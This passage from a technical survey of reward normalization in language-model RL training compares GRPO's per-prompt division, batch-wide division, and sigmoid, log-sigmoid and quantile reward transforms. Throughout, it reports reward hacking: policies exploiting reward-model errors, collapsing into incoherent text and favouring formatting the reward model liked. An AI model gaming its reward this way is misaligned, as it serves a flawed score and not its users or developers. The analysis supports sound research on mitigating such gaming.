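Bay and Yearick leave the KL penalty out of their analysis. When the penalty is a separate loss, the division rescales only the reward. For a large group, it multiplies the reward by 1/σ(x), where σ(x) is the spread of the current policy's scores on prompt x. Multiplying the reward by a(x) gives an effective β of β/a(x), so the effective β on prompt x is β·σ(x). If β is 0.1, the effective β is 0.02 on a prompt with a spread of 0.2 and 0.3 on a prompt with a spread of 3.

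Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread equalizes how far the policy moves on different prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution with spread s, the formula from the section on scale gives a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) at the optimum for raw scores. Dividing by s is equivalent to replacing β with β·s, which makes the divergence 1/(2β²) for any s. At β = 0.5, the policy moves 2 nats on every prompt. With raw scores, it would move 0.02 nats on a prompt with a spread of 0.1 and 8 nats on a prompt with a spread of 2.

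In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks and sorted the prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards. The gradient of the reward term grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the combined gradient of the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same in all six. Those two terms therefore made up most of the update on low-variance prompts. The policy could then drift towards stock reasoning that ignored the prompt, so Wang and colleagues trained only on the prompts with the highest variance. Dividing by σ instead strengthens the reward term on low-variance prompts, even if the remaining differences in reward are noise.

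A prompt with two possible answers shows how much weaker the penalty becomes. This calculation is original, and none of the papers named here tests its numbers. Suppose the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Let p be the policy's chance of giving the right answer and L = log(p/(1−p)) its log-odds, with L₀ for the reference policy. A small increase in L raises the expected reward at the rate p(1−p) and the KL divergence at the rate p(1−p)·(L − L₀). Training settles where a small increase in L raises the expected reward and the penalty, which is the KL divergence times its coefficient, by the same amount.

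With centering only, the reward's push is (G−1)/G of its full size:

(G−1)/G · p(1−p) = β · p(1−p) · (L − L₀)

The factor p(1−p) cancels, which leaves L − L₀ = (G−1)/(Gβ).

With the division, the reward's push is the average of σ over all the groups the policy might produce. If β is small, the policy ends up close to p = 1. Almost every mixed group then contains exactly one wrong answer. The probability of such a group is about G(1−p), and its σ is √(G−1)/G, so the average push is about √(G−1)·(1−p). The penalty's push is about β·(1−p)·(L − L₀). Setting the two equal gives

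L − L₀ ≈ √(G−1)/β

The division therefore weakens the penalty by a factor of G/√(G−1).

| Group size G | (L − L₀)·β with centering only | (L − L₀)·β with division, small β | Penalty weaker by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 7.94 | 8.1 |

The factor comes from the single wrong answer. In a group of eight, centering gives it an advantage of −0.875, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into −2.65. Developers usually choose the group size to fit their compute budget, but with the division it also sets the strength of the penalty. Going from 8 answers to 64 triples the policy's shift in log-odds, compared with a 12% increase under centering alone.

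The difference in probabilities can be large. Suppose β = 0.5, G = 8 and the reference policy gives the right answer half the time. Training settles at 85% right answers with centering only and at 99.5% with the division. If the reference policy is right only once in 1,000 attempts, training settles at 0.6% with centering only and at 9.7% with the division.

These figures assume that the program follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE++* that GRPO's estimator for the KL loss has the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Training then settles at a different point, but the division still weakens the penalty. For small β, it reduces the remaining share of wrong answers by the same factor, G/√(G−1).

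### The argument from curvature

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to choose step sizes. Gradient ascent can safely take long steps where the objective is nearly straight, but they can overshoot where it curves sharply. The usual rule therefore makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature. A single learning rate for all prompts has to be small enough for the prompt whose objective curves most sharply.

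Ge and colleagues study a simplified policy in which each answer's probability comes from a softmax over fixed features, with exactly one right answer per prompt. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward at the current policy is at most a constant times p(1−p), which is σ². Because an update moves the policy, they also need to bound the curvature nearby. Within a distance proportional to σ, the curvature stays below a constant times σ. Dividing the update by σ therefore adapts the step to the curvature.

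Their theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient reached within T training steps, with and without division by σ. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/T. GRPO's bound is C times the bound without division, where C is 2.5 times the average σ over the run. GRPO's bound is therefore smaller when the average σ is below 0.4, the value for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. This happens when most prompts are either hard or nearly solved.

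The theorem assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't account for noise from small groups or from the reward, and it includes no KL penalty. It also requires updates for different prompts to be at right angles, so that learning one prompt doesn't disturb another. Ge and colleagues checked this during training and found it nearly true at the start but not by the end. A second theorem drops this requirement, but it covers a variant that also samples prompts in proportion to σ. In addition, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee faster training.

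The experiments used groups of eight and compared three treatments of the same centered rewards: dividing by each prompt's σ, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dividing by each prompt's σ gave the highest training accuracy. The three treatments performed about the same for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by each prompt's σ was ahead of not dividing by about 3 points on easy prompts and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close.

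With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on prompts it could already mostly solve, the three methods ended within one standard deviation of each other across three random seeds. On a harder training set, per-prompt division again scored highest on held-out competition problems, followed by batch-wide division and then no division, but this comparison used a single seed. Ge and colleagues conclude that per-prompt division helps when prompts still differ in difficulty. They did not test learned reward scores.

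### Noisy scores and random outcomes

The curvature argument assumes that every difference in reward is real, but some of the differences a learned reward model produces are errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as the answer's true quality plus noise. The group's variance is then roughly the variance of the true quality plus the variance of the noise, and the division scales every group to the same total variance.

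Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of two prompts. The true quality of the answers varies by 1.0 on the first and by 0.1 on the second.

| | First prompt: real differences | First prompt: noise | Second prompt: real differences | Second prompt: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With division | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The division doesn't change the ratio of real differences to noise within a prompt. It triples the weight of the second prompt, where most of the differences are noise. If the KL penalty is a separate loss, its effective strength on that prompt also falls to about a third. Because a reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer, the policy can learn to exploit that error.

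Li and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt scored by a learned reward model. They used GPT-4o to judge the results. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers, and NoveltyBench counts how many different answers the model gives to the same prompt.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
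|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| ArenaHard v2.0, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The intervals around the two ArenaHard results overlap slightly. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rewards that favoured variety. Removing the division improved every measure except one ArenaHard score, which fell by 0.9 points. For one of these rewards, the number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49.

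Removing the division also changes the effective β from β·σ(x) to roughly β, so these runs differ in both the strength of the KL penalty and the weight of each prompt. The comparison supports removing the division from this recipe, but it doesn't prove that less noise caused the gain. Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also switched off the division, and report that an ablation supported this choice. Their reward was a weighted average of scores from a checklist, an overall judgement by a language model and, for some prompts, automatic tests of explicit requirements. All four models they trained with it on instruction following, writing and decision support improved on average.

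The division can also change which answer is best, even with a perfectly accurate reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained policies to state the probability q that an event will happen. The policy receives log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. On average, this reward is highest when q is the true probability.

All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so σ depends on whether the event happened. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half of the forecasts are 0.8 and half are 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 scores 0.118 more than 0.8 if the event happens and 0.693 less if it does not. On average it scores 0.044 less, so the policy should prefer 0.8. Dividing by σ, however, gives the forecast of 0.9 an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not. Its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so the policy learns to forecast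 0.9. By the same logic, 0.95 then beats 0.9, and so on up to the highest forecast available.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this pattern. In a simulation with 20 categories of events, GRPO training produced forecasts of 0.99 when the true probability was above one half and 0.01 when it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments and measured its calibration error, the average gap between its forecasts and how often the events occurred.

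| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The problem would not have shown up in the accuracy column, which only records whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%. The result applies when one random outcome determines the whole group's rewards. If each answer's reward has its own independent noise, the distortion takes a different form.

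### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

A program can subtract each prompt's mean reward and then divide all the resulting advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. If a batch has two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, the divisor is √((0.01 + 4)/2) = 1.42.

| Divisor | Advantage of an answer one spread above average, prompt 1 | Same, prompt 2 | Effective β, prompt 1 | Effective β, prompt 2 |
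|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.00 | β | β |
| Each prompt's σ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1β | 2β |
| The batch's standard deviation | 0.07 | 1.41 | 1.42β | 1.42β |

Like per-prompt division, batch-wide division removes the reward model's units. It also preserves the relative sizes of score differences across prompts and gives all prompts the same effective β. That β still changes during training if the batch's standard deviation changes.

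Hu and colleagues propose two versions of this approach. The first, which needs only one answer per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and whitens the result over the batch, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. The second subtracts the group mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation and adds the KL penalty as a separate loss.

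Hu and colleagues object to per-prompt division partly because the divisor, the group's standard deviation σ, is unreliable in a group of four or eight. An answer with an unusually high score also raises σ, which reduces its own advantage. In a group of four, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 and scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10 both give the best answer an advantage of 1.73. For normally distributed scores, they prove that this effect makes an answer's average advantage not proportional to its true advantage. In a batch of 1,024 answers, a single answer barely affects the divisor. No advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G−1), so advantages cannot explode when the scores are nearly equal, as Hu and colleagues warn, but the division can enlarge tiny score differences by an arbitrarily large factor.

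In their chat experiment, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts with a reward model built from about 700,000 comparisons. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ reached strong rewards at a much lower divergence. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's curves as a sign of reward hacking, but the two methods scored almost the same on the ArenaHard chat benchmark, 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for REINFORCE++. A weaker KL penalty could also produce these curves, since GRPO's effective β is below its configured value if the reward model's spread is below 1. The runs also differed in the number of answers per prompt (four for GRPO, one for REINFORCE++) and in how they applied the penalty.

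On tasks with checkable answers, Hu and colleagues found that GRPO fitted its training prompts better than REINFORCE++ but generalized worse. After training on only 30 competition problems from 2024, GRPO solved 95% of them and none from the 2025 competition, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. On logic puzzles, GRPO did about as well as REINFORCE++ on easy cases but worse on harder ones, averaging 55.7 against 62.1. With a larger mathematics training set, the differences were small. GRPO scored 73.0 against 72.0 on problems like those in training, and 59.2 against 60.5 on a different competition.

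The test that best isolates the effect of the divisor involved training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python. The model averaged 24.1% over five competitions when trained with the second version of REINFORCE++, 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. REINFORCE++ and GRPO also used different KL estimators, so the divisor may not explain the whole gap between them.

Hu and colleagues also quote ScaleRL, a 16,000 GPU-hour study by Khatri and colleagues, as finding batch-level division "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". They present LitePPO as independent confirmation that a batch-wide standard deviation works better, but its author list includes a Jian Hu, which is also the name of the first author of REINFORCE++.

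These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found per-prompt division better than batch-wide division but mostly measured accuracy on the training prompts. GRPO also did better on the training prompts in the 30-problem experiment. Per-prompt division may help a policy fit its training prompts faster without improving its answers to new ones. The exception is the single-seed run with the 7-billion-parameter model, where per-prompt division also did better on held-out problems.

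### Checked answers and learned scores

Whether to divide by each prompt's σ depends mainly on how small σ can get. With 0/1 rewards and G = 8, a mixed group's σ is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can increase one mixed group's weight relative to another's by at most about 50%. A reliable checker also adds no noise for the division to amplify. These two facts may explain why Li and colleagues found little effect on mathematics problems.

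Learned scores have no such lower limit. If a group's σ is 2 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, dividing by σ changes their relative weight by a factor of 100. Prompts whose scores barely differ gain the most weight, and on those prompts errors in the reward model are most likely to decide which answer ranks first.

The KL penalty is another reason to treat the two cases differently. Many developers switch it off for tasks with checkable answers, so the change in effective β doesn't matter there. They usually keep it with a learned reward model, where per-prompt division weakens the penalty most on the prompts with the smallest score differences.

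For learned scores, it is therefore safer to subtract the group mean and divide by one number for all prompts. That number can be the batch's standard deviation or a spread measured once on the reference policy's answers, and the latter also stops the effective β from drifting. For deterministic 0/1 rewards, dividing by each group's own standard deviation is also reasonable. It may speed up progress on very hard prompts, but it also gives extra weight to almost solved ones, and large groups strengthen both effects. If the correct answer depends on a random outcome, the forecasting results favour not dividing by the group's standard deviation.

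A developer who removes the division from an existing GRPO recipe also has to adjust β. With 0/1 rewards, G = 8 and a configured β of 0.1, the effective β in mixed groups was between 0.033 and 0.05. Keeping β at 0.1 would therefore make the penalty two to three times stronger, while lowering it to 0.04 would roughly preserve the old balance. With learned scores, the developer can instead multiply β by the typical spread of the scores for one prompt.

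## Applying a sigmoid, log-sigmoid or quantile transformation

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation keeps the score gaps on one prompt in the same proportion to each other. The log-sigmoid, sigmoid and quantile transformations are designed to change these proportions, mostly by shrinking the gaps between answers that already score well. With a positive β, this changes the optimal policy, so a developer needs a reason to prefer the new optimum.

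People usually apply these transformations because reward models become less reliable at high scores. With raw scores, a 2-point gain counts the same for an excellent answer as for a bad one, but the excellent answer's gain is more likely to come from an error in the reward model.

### Log-sigmoid of the centered score

Wang and colleagues start from the policy they want and work back to the reward that produces it. They want a policy that writes like the reference policy but gives only good answers. Let P(good|x,y) be the probability that answer y to prompt x is good. By Bayes' rule, the good answers of the reference policy have the distribution

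π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y) / constant

To sample from this distribution, the reference policy would write answers and a judge would keep each one with probability P(good|x,y). Wang and colleagues raise this probability to the power 1/β to control how strict the selection is. With β = 0.1, the judge keeps an answer only after rating it good in ten out of ten independent judgements.

For a transformed score u, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(u/β). It equals the desired policy when u = log P(good|x,y).

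It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt and call y good if a person would prefer it to that answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this preference as σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score. The transformed score is therefore

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

For example, suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log 999 − log 99 = 2.31, so at β = 1 the optimal policy for raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer against the other by e^2.31, about 10. Their log-sigmoid scores differ by log 0.999 − log 0.99 = 0.009, which multiplies the odds by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for log-sigmoid scores. Few reward models can reliably tell a 99% answer from a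 99.9% answer, so with raw scores, a difference that may be an error can dominate training.

The log-sigmoid has little effect on how the optimal policy weights poor answers relative to each other. Suppose one answer beats the reference 1% of the time and another 10%. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the second answer's probability relative to the first's by a factor of 11 with raw scores and 10 with transformed ones.

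The transformed score has no lower limit but cannot exceed 0, and the reference answer scores log 0.5 = −0.69. No answer can therefore score more than 0.69 above the reference answer, so the optimal policy can raise an answer's odds relative to the reference answer by at most a factor of 2^(1/β), or 1,024 at β = 0.1.

The derivation treats score differences as log-odds, so the scale of the scores matters. Halving all scores before applying the log-sigmoid makes an answer that beats the reference 88% of the time look like one that beats it 73% of the time. A reward model that is overconfident on its training comparisons has the opposite problem, because its scores reach the flat part of the curve too early.

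### Choosing the reference score

The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line far below the reference score and almost flat far above it. If the reference score is too low, the reward flattens while the answers are still mediocre. If the reference score is too high, the transformed reward is close to the raw score minus a constant. Wang and colleagues recommend using the score of a good answer that the policy can realistically reach and that the reward model can judge.

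For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the standard. Refusals would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the reference policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores. They assumed that each prompt's scores follow a normal distribution and trained one model to predict the mean and another to predict the standard deviation. The 85th percentile is then the mean plus 1.04 standard deviations.

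Using one reference score for all prompts doesn't work, because comparison data don't determine each prompt's offset. Suppose scores average 5 on one prompt and −5 on another only because of their offsets. With a reference score of 0, the log-sigmoid multiplies small gaps between scores near the average by 0.007 on the first prompt and by 0.993 on the second. The effective β is about 150 times larger on the first prompt, even if the answers to both prompts are equally good.

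### Experiments with the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The reward models had 220 million parameters. They tried several values of β with both the raw and transformed scores and ran each for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough to converge. They compared policies by their measured KL divergence.

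One test used a larger reward model, which the policy was not trained on, to check whether each answer beat the 85th percentile of the reference policy's answers (the 95th for harmlessness). The other used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare the policy's answers directly with the reference policy's. In both tests, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the untransformed reward at every level of KL divergence. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the one used to train the policy, so the two may share some errors.

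At about the same KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores. They also relied less on formatting helpful answers as lists and on telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both of which the reward models favoured.

The β values in these experiments show how much weaker the transformed reward is. For helpfulness, β ranged from 0.088 to 0.285 with raw scores and from 0.020 to 0.140 with transformed scores. If both ranges cover the same KL divergences, the raw scores required about twice the β at the strong-penalty end and more than four times the β at the weak end. This is expected, because a weaker penalty lets the policy reach higher scores, where the transformation is flatter.

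An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score alone did not change the results, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts for a shift that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, with a reference score of 0 for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw score, and only the two parts together improved on it.

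### Sigmoid of the centered score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their reward is

σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

averaged over several reference answers, ten by default, which the reference policy writes. They call the method Preference as Reward, because the reward is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that someone would prefer the new answer to one from the reference policy.

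Fu and colleagues base the method on two principles. The first is that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make the critic's errors large, which distorts the advantages. They prove that the variance of the critic's target is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Their experiments used γ = 0.999, so this limit is one million, which is too loose to be informative for rewards between 0 and 1. Their plots of the critic's loss are better evidence, since the loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid than with raw scores.

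The second principle is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its centered scores start around 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. The curve flattens at higher scores, where Fu and colleagues found reward hacking more common.

They also found that the reward model's estimated probability of beating a reference answer tracked the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, up to about 0.8. Above that, the relationship weakened.

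The table shows how much reward an answer gains as its chance of beating the reference answer improves.

| Chance of beating the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | +2.40 | +2.30 | +0.09 |
| 10% to 50% | +2.20 | +1.61 | +0.40 |
| 50% to 90% | +2.20 | +0.59 | +0.40 |
| 90% to 99% | +2.40 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| 99% to 99.9% | +2.31 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid have similar effects on the rewards of very good answers. When a poor answer improves, its reward barely rises under the sigmoid but still rises noticeably under the log-sigmoid.

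### Slopes and learning speed

Near a given score, the effective β is β divided by the transformation's slope at that score. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the slope of σ(z) is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)).

| Distance from the reference score | Log-sigmoid slope | Effective β, if β = 0.1 | Sigmoid slope | Effective β, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
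| +4 | 0.018 | 5.6 | 0.018 | 5.7 |

With a sigmoid, the policy learns slowly from very poor answers as well as from very good ones. Suppose the policy's two typical answers to one prompt score −4 and −3 relative to the reference, and its two typical answers to another prompt score 0 and 1. With raw scores, both prompts have a gap of 1. With the log-sigmoid, the gaps are 0.97 and 0.38, so the prompt with poor answers gets more weight. With the sigmoid, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.23, so the prompt with poor answers gets about an eighth as much weight as the other.

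Whitening the advantages or using Adam would not correct this imbalance, because both rescale the update from the whole batch. Raising the learning rate would enlarge the updates from the other prompts too.

Fu and colleagues tested a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, so training started on a flat section. The slope at a centered score of 0 was 0.0004, almost 700 times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's. Win rates were lower early in training, and reward hacking appeared later, after the policy had passed the steep section.

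When the reference answers come from the starting policy, most answers begin near the steep middle of the sigmoid. With references from human experts or a much stronger model, answers to many prompts could start with a score of −4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The log-sigmoid is safer there because its slope is close to 1 for poor answers. But it has no lower limit, so an answer with a score of −30 gives the critic a target of about −30.

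The slope at the start also determines how much to reduce β. Replacing the raw score with a sigmoid makes the penalty about four times stronger relative to the reward near the reference score, so dividing β by 4 restores the initial balance. With a log-sigmoid centered on a typical answer, the divisor is 2. If the reference is the 85th percentile and the spread is 1, a typical answer lies 1.04 points below the reference, where the slope is 0.74, so the divisor is 1.4. The penalty still grows relatively stronger as scores rise, which is the purpose of these transformations.

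### Experiments with the sigmoid

In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts and evaluated each method after one pass, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The AlpacaEval score is the share of answers the judge preferred to the reference policy's, corrected for length. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
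|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardization | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The raw score's 0.1% comes from a policy that had collapsed into incoherent text. When asked for presentation slides about microchips in aerospace, one such policy wrote about "celestial gardens". Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was to keep the win rate high for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

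The comparison used β = 0.005 for every method, so each transformation changed both the shape of the reward and the strength of the penalty relative to it. To estimate the size of this effect, we assume that raw scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The table gives the KL divergence at the optimum for β = 0.005, calculated by numerically integrating the formula for π⋆. The last column gives the β that would produce the same divergence with raw scores. None of these values were measured in the experiment.

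| Reward | KL at the optimum (nats) | Equivalent β for raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 20,000 | 0.005 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 12 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid, reference at the mean | 8.3 | 0.25 |
| Quantile under the reference policy | 4.3 | 0.34 |

At β = 0.005, the penalty has almost no effect with raw scores, while the sigmoid's optimal policy is as close to the reference policy as the optimal policy for raw scores with a β about 50 times larger. Real runs may stop long before the optimum, but a fair test would still have to tune β separately for each reward. Fu and colleagues varied β only for the raw score. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate, as did capping the raw score.

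Min-max scaling came within 4 percentage points of the sigmoid, which also suggests that the strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. This method subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. At any moment it is an affine transformation, so it only changes the effective β. If the scores have ranged over 20 points, a β of 0.005 acts like 0.1, and the penalty grows stronger whenever the policy finds a new extreme.

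In a second pass over the data, win rates fell with min-max scaling but stayed fairly stable with the sigmoid. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the sigmoid's levelling off helps in some way other than strengthening the penalty, although a larger β might also have stabilized the min-max run.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because it came at a β of 0.005 and their lowest β for a single log-sigmoid reward was 0.020. At the smaller β, the policy can reach higher rewards, where the reward model is less reliable.

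Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with GPT-5-nano as judge. To check the judge, two of the authors rated 200 comparisons themselves and agreed with it on about 75% of them. The benefit depended on the model and the algorithm:

- With PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the two larger models then collapsed. Training with the sigmoid remained stable in all three.
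- Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward, and both improved gradually. Fu and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on reasoning may have made it less sensitive.
- With GRPO, the sigmoid helped Llama3.1-8B, which ended at a win rate of about 62% against 52% for raw scores. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, at about 84% against 81%.

In several of these comparisons, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, matched or beat the sigmoid. For Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached about 74%.

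Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid has a smaller effect under GRPO because it mainly stabilizes the critic, which GRPO lacks. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening.

| | Score 3 | Score 3.5 | Score 4 | Score 4.5 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score minus the group mean | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
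| Sigmoid minus the group mean | −0.025 | −0.007 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| GRPO advantage, raw score | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| GRPO advantage, sigmoid | −1.71 | −0.47 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The sigmoid shrinks the best answer's advantage by a factor of 63 when each group's rewards are centered but not divided by their standard deviation. With the division, the advantage falls only from 1.41 to 1.08. A developer who wants the sigmoid to reduce the pressure on high-scoring answers should therefore center the rewards without dividing them.

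### Quantile under the reference policy

Balashankar and colleagues replace each answer's score with the fraction of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. An answer that beats 80% of them receives 0.8. They call this step calibration. The sigmoid reward is smoother because it averages the estimated probability of beating each reference answer, whereas the quantile counts each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. Multiplying all raw scores by a very large number brings the sigmoid reward close to the quantile.

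Applying an increasing function to the reward doesn't change an answer's quantile, so the reward model's offset and scale don't matter. If no two answers tie, the quantile reward of the reference policy's answers is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. For example, 10% of the answers get a reward between 0.3 and 0.4, and another 10% get one between 0.8 and 0.9.

This makes the policy move equally far on every prompt. Under the reference policy, the quantile q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(q/β), so its density at q is e^(q/β)/Z, with

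Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

KL = E[q]/β − log Z

At β = 0.1, the average quantile under the optimal policy is 0.900, so E[q]/β is 9.00. Subtracting log Z, which is 7.70, gives a divergence of 1.30 nats. This value does not depend on the prompt, the reward model or the reference policy. For small β, the divergence is approximately log(1/β) − 1, so even β = 0.01 gives only 3.6 nats.

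Dividing rewards by each prompt's spread also gives equal divergences across prompts, but only if the reward distributions have the same shape. The quantile transformation does so for any continuous distribution.

The result doesn't hold for scores with many ties. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the reference policy is right with probability p. A correct answer scores higher than the wrong ones and ties with the other correct ones, so its quantile is 1 − p/2, counting ties as half. A wrong answer's quantile is (1 − p)/2. The gap is always 0.5, so the transformation only halves the reward, which doubles the effective β, and the KL divergence still depends on p.

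Like per-prompt division, the quantile transformation magnifies tiny score differences, even if they are noise. It also flattens at both ends. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2, its slope is 0.20 at the mean and 0.027 at 4 points above or below it. The policy therefore learns slowly from very poor answers, as it does with the sigmoid.

Estimating the quantile takes many samples. Balashankar and colleagues generate 100 answers per prompt from the reference policy before training and count how many of them a new answer beats. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that the estimate is within 0.14 of the true quantile for all answers to a prompt at once. For a single answer near the 90th percentile, the typical error is about 0.03. The estimate is least useful for the best answers, because an answer at the 99th percentile has a 37% chance of beating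 all 100 samples and getting the same reward as the best possible answer. Fu and colleagues found that one reference answer per prompt was enough for the sigmoid.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models with PPO on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries, at β values from 0.01 to 0.09. A larger reward model judged the results. On the two dialogue tasks, the quantile reward won more often at a given KL divergence than the raw score and several methods that imitate best-of-n. On summaries, it did about as well as the best of them. In a test with 100 answers per prompt, it performed about as well as GRPO, which is plausible because both methods remove each prompt's offset and scale.

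The paper also claims that calibration reduces reward hacking, but its test is hard to interpret. The researchers added phrases such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the training data, then to the rejected answers in the test data. The calibrated reward models ranked more of the test pairs correctly than the uncalibrated ones. But an exact quantile transformation cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from how the researchers trained or estimated the calibrated models. It may not carry over to a program that only counts how many sampled answers a given answer beats.

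Since every prompt has the same reward distribution, a developer can calculate the win rate and KL divergence for any function of the quantile before training. Balashankar and colleagues use this to train a policy for the way people will sample from it. If the deployed system will pick the best of four answers, only high quantiles matter, and e^(10q) works well as a reward. Unlike the sigmoid, this function gets steeper towards the top. If an attacker will resample until the model gives a harmful answer, the worst answers matter most, and −e^(−10q) works better. The largest improvements in the corresponding win rates over the best alternative method ranged from 3% to 8%, depending on the task.

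### The heavy-tail argument for limiting the reward

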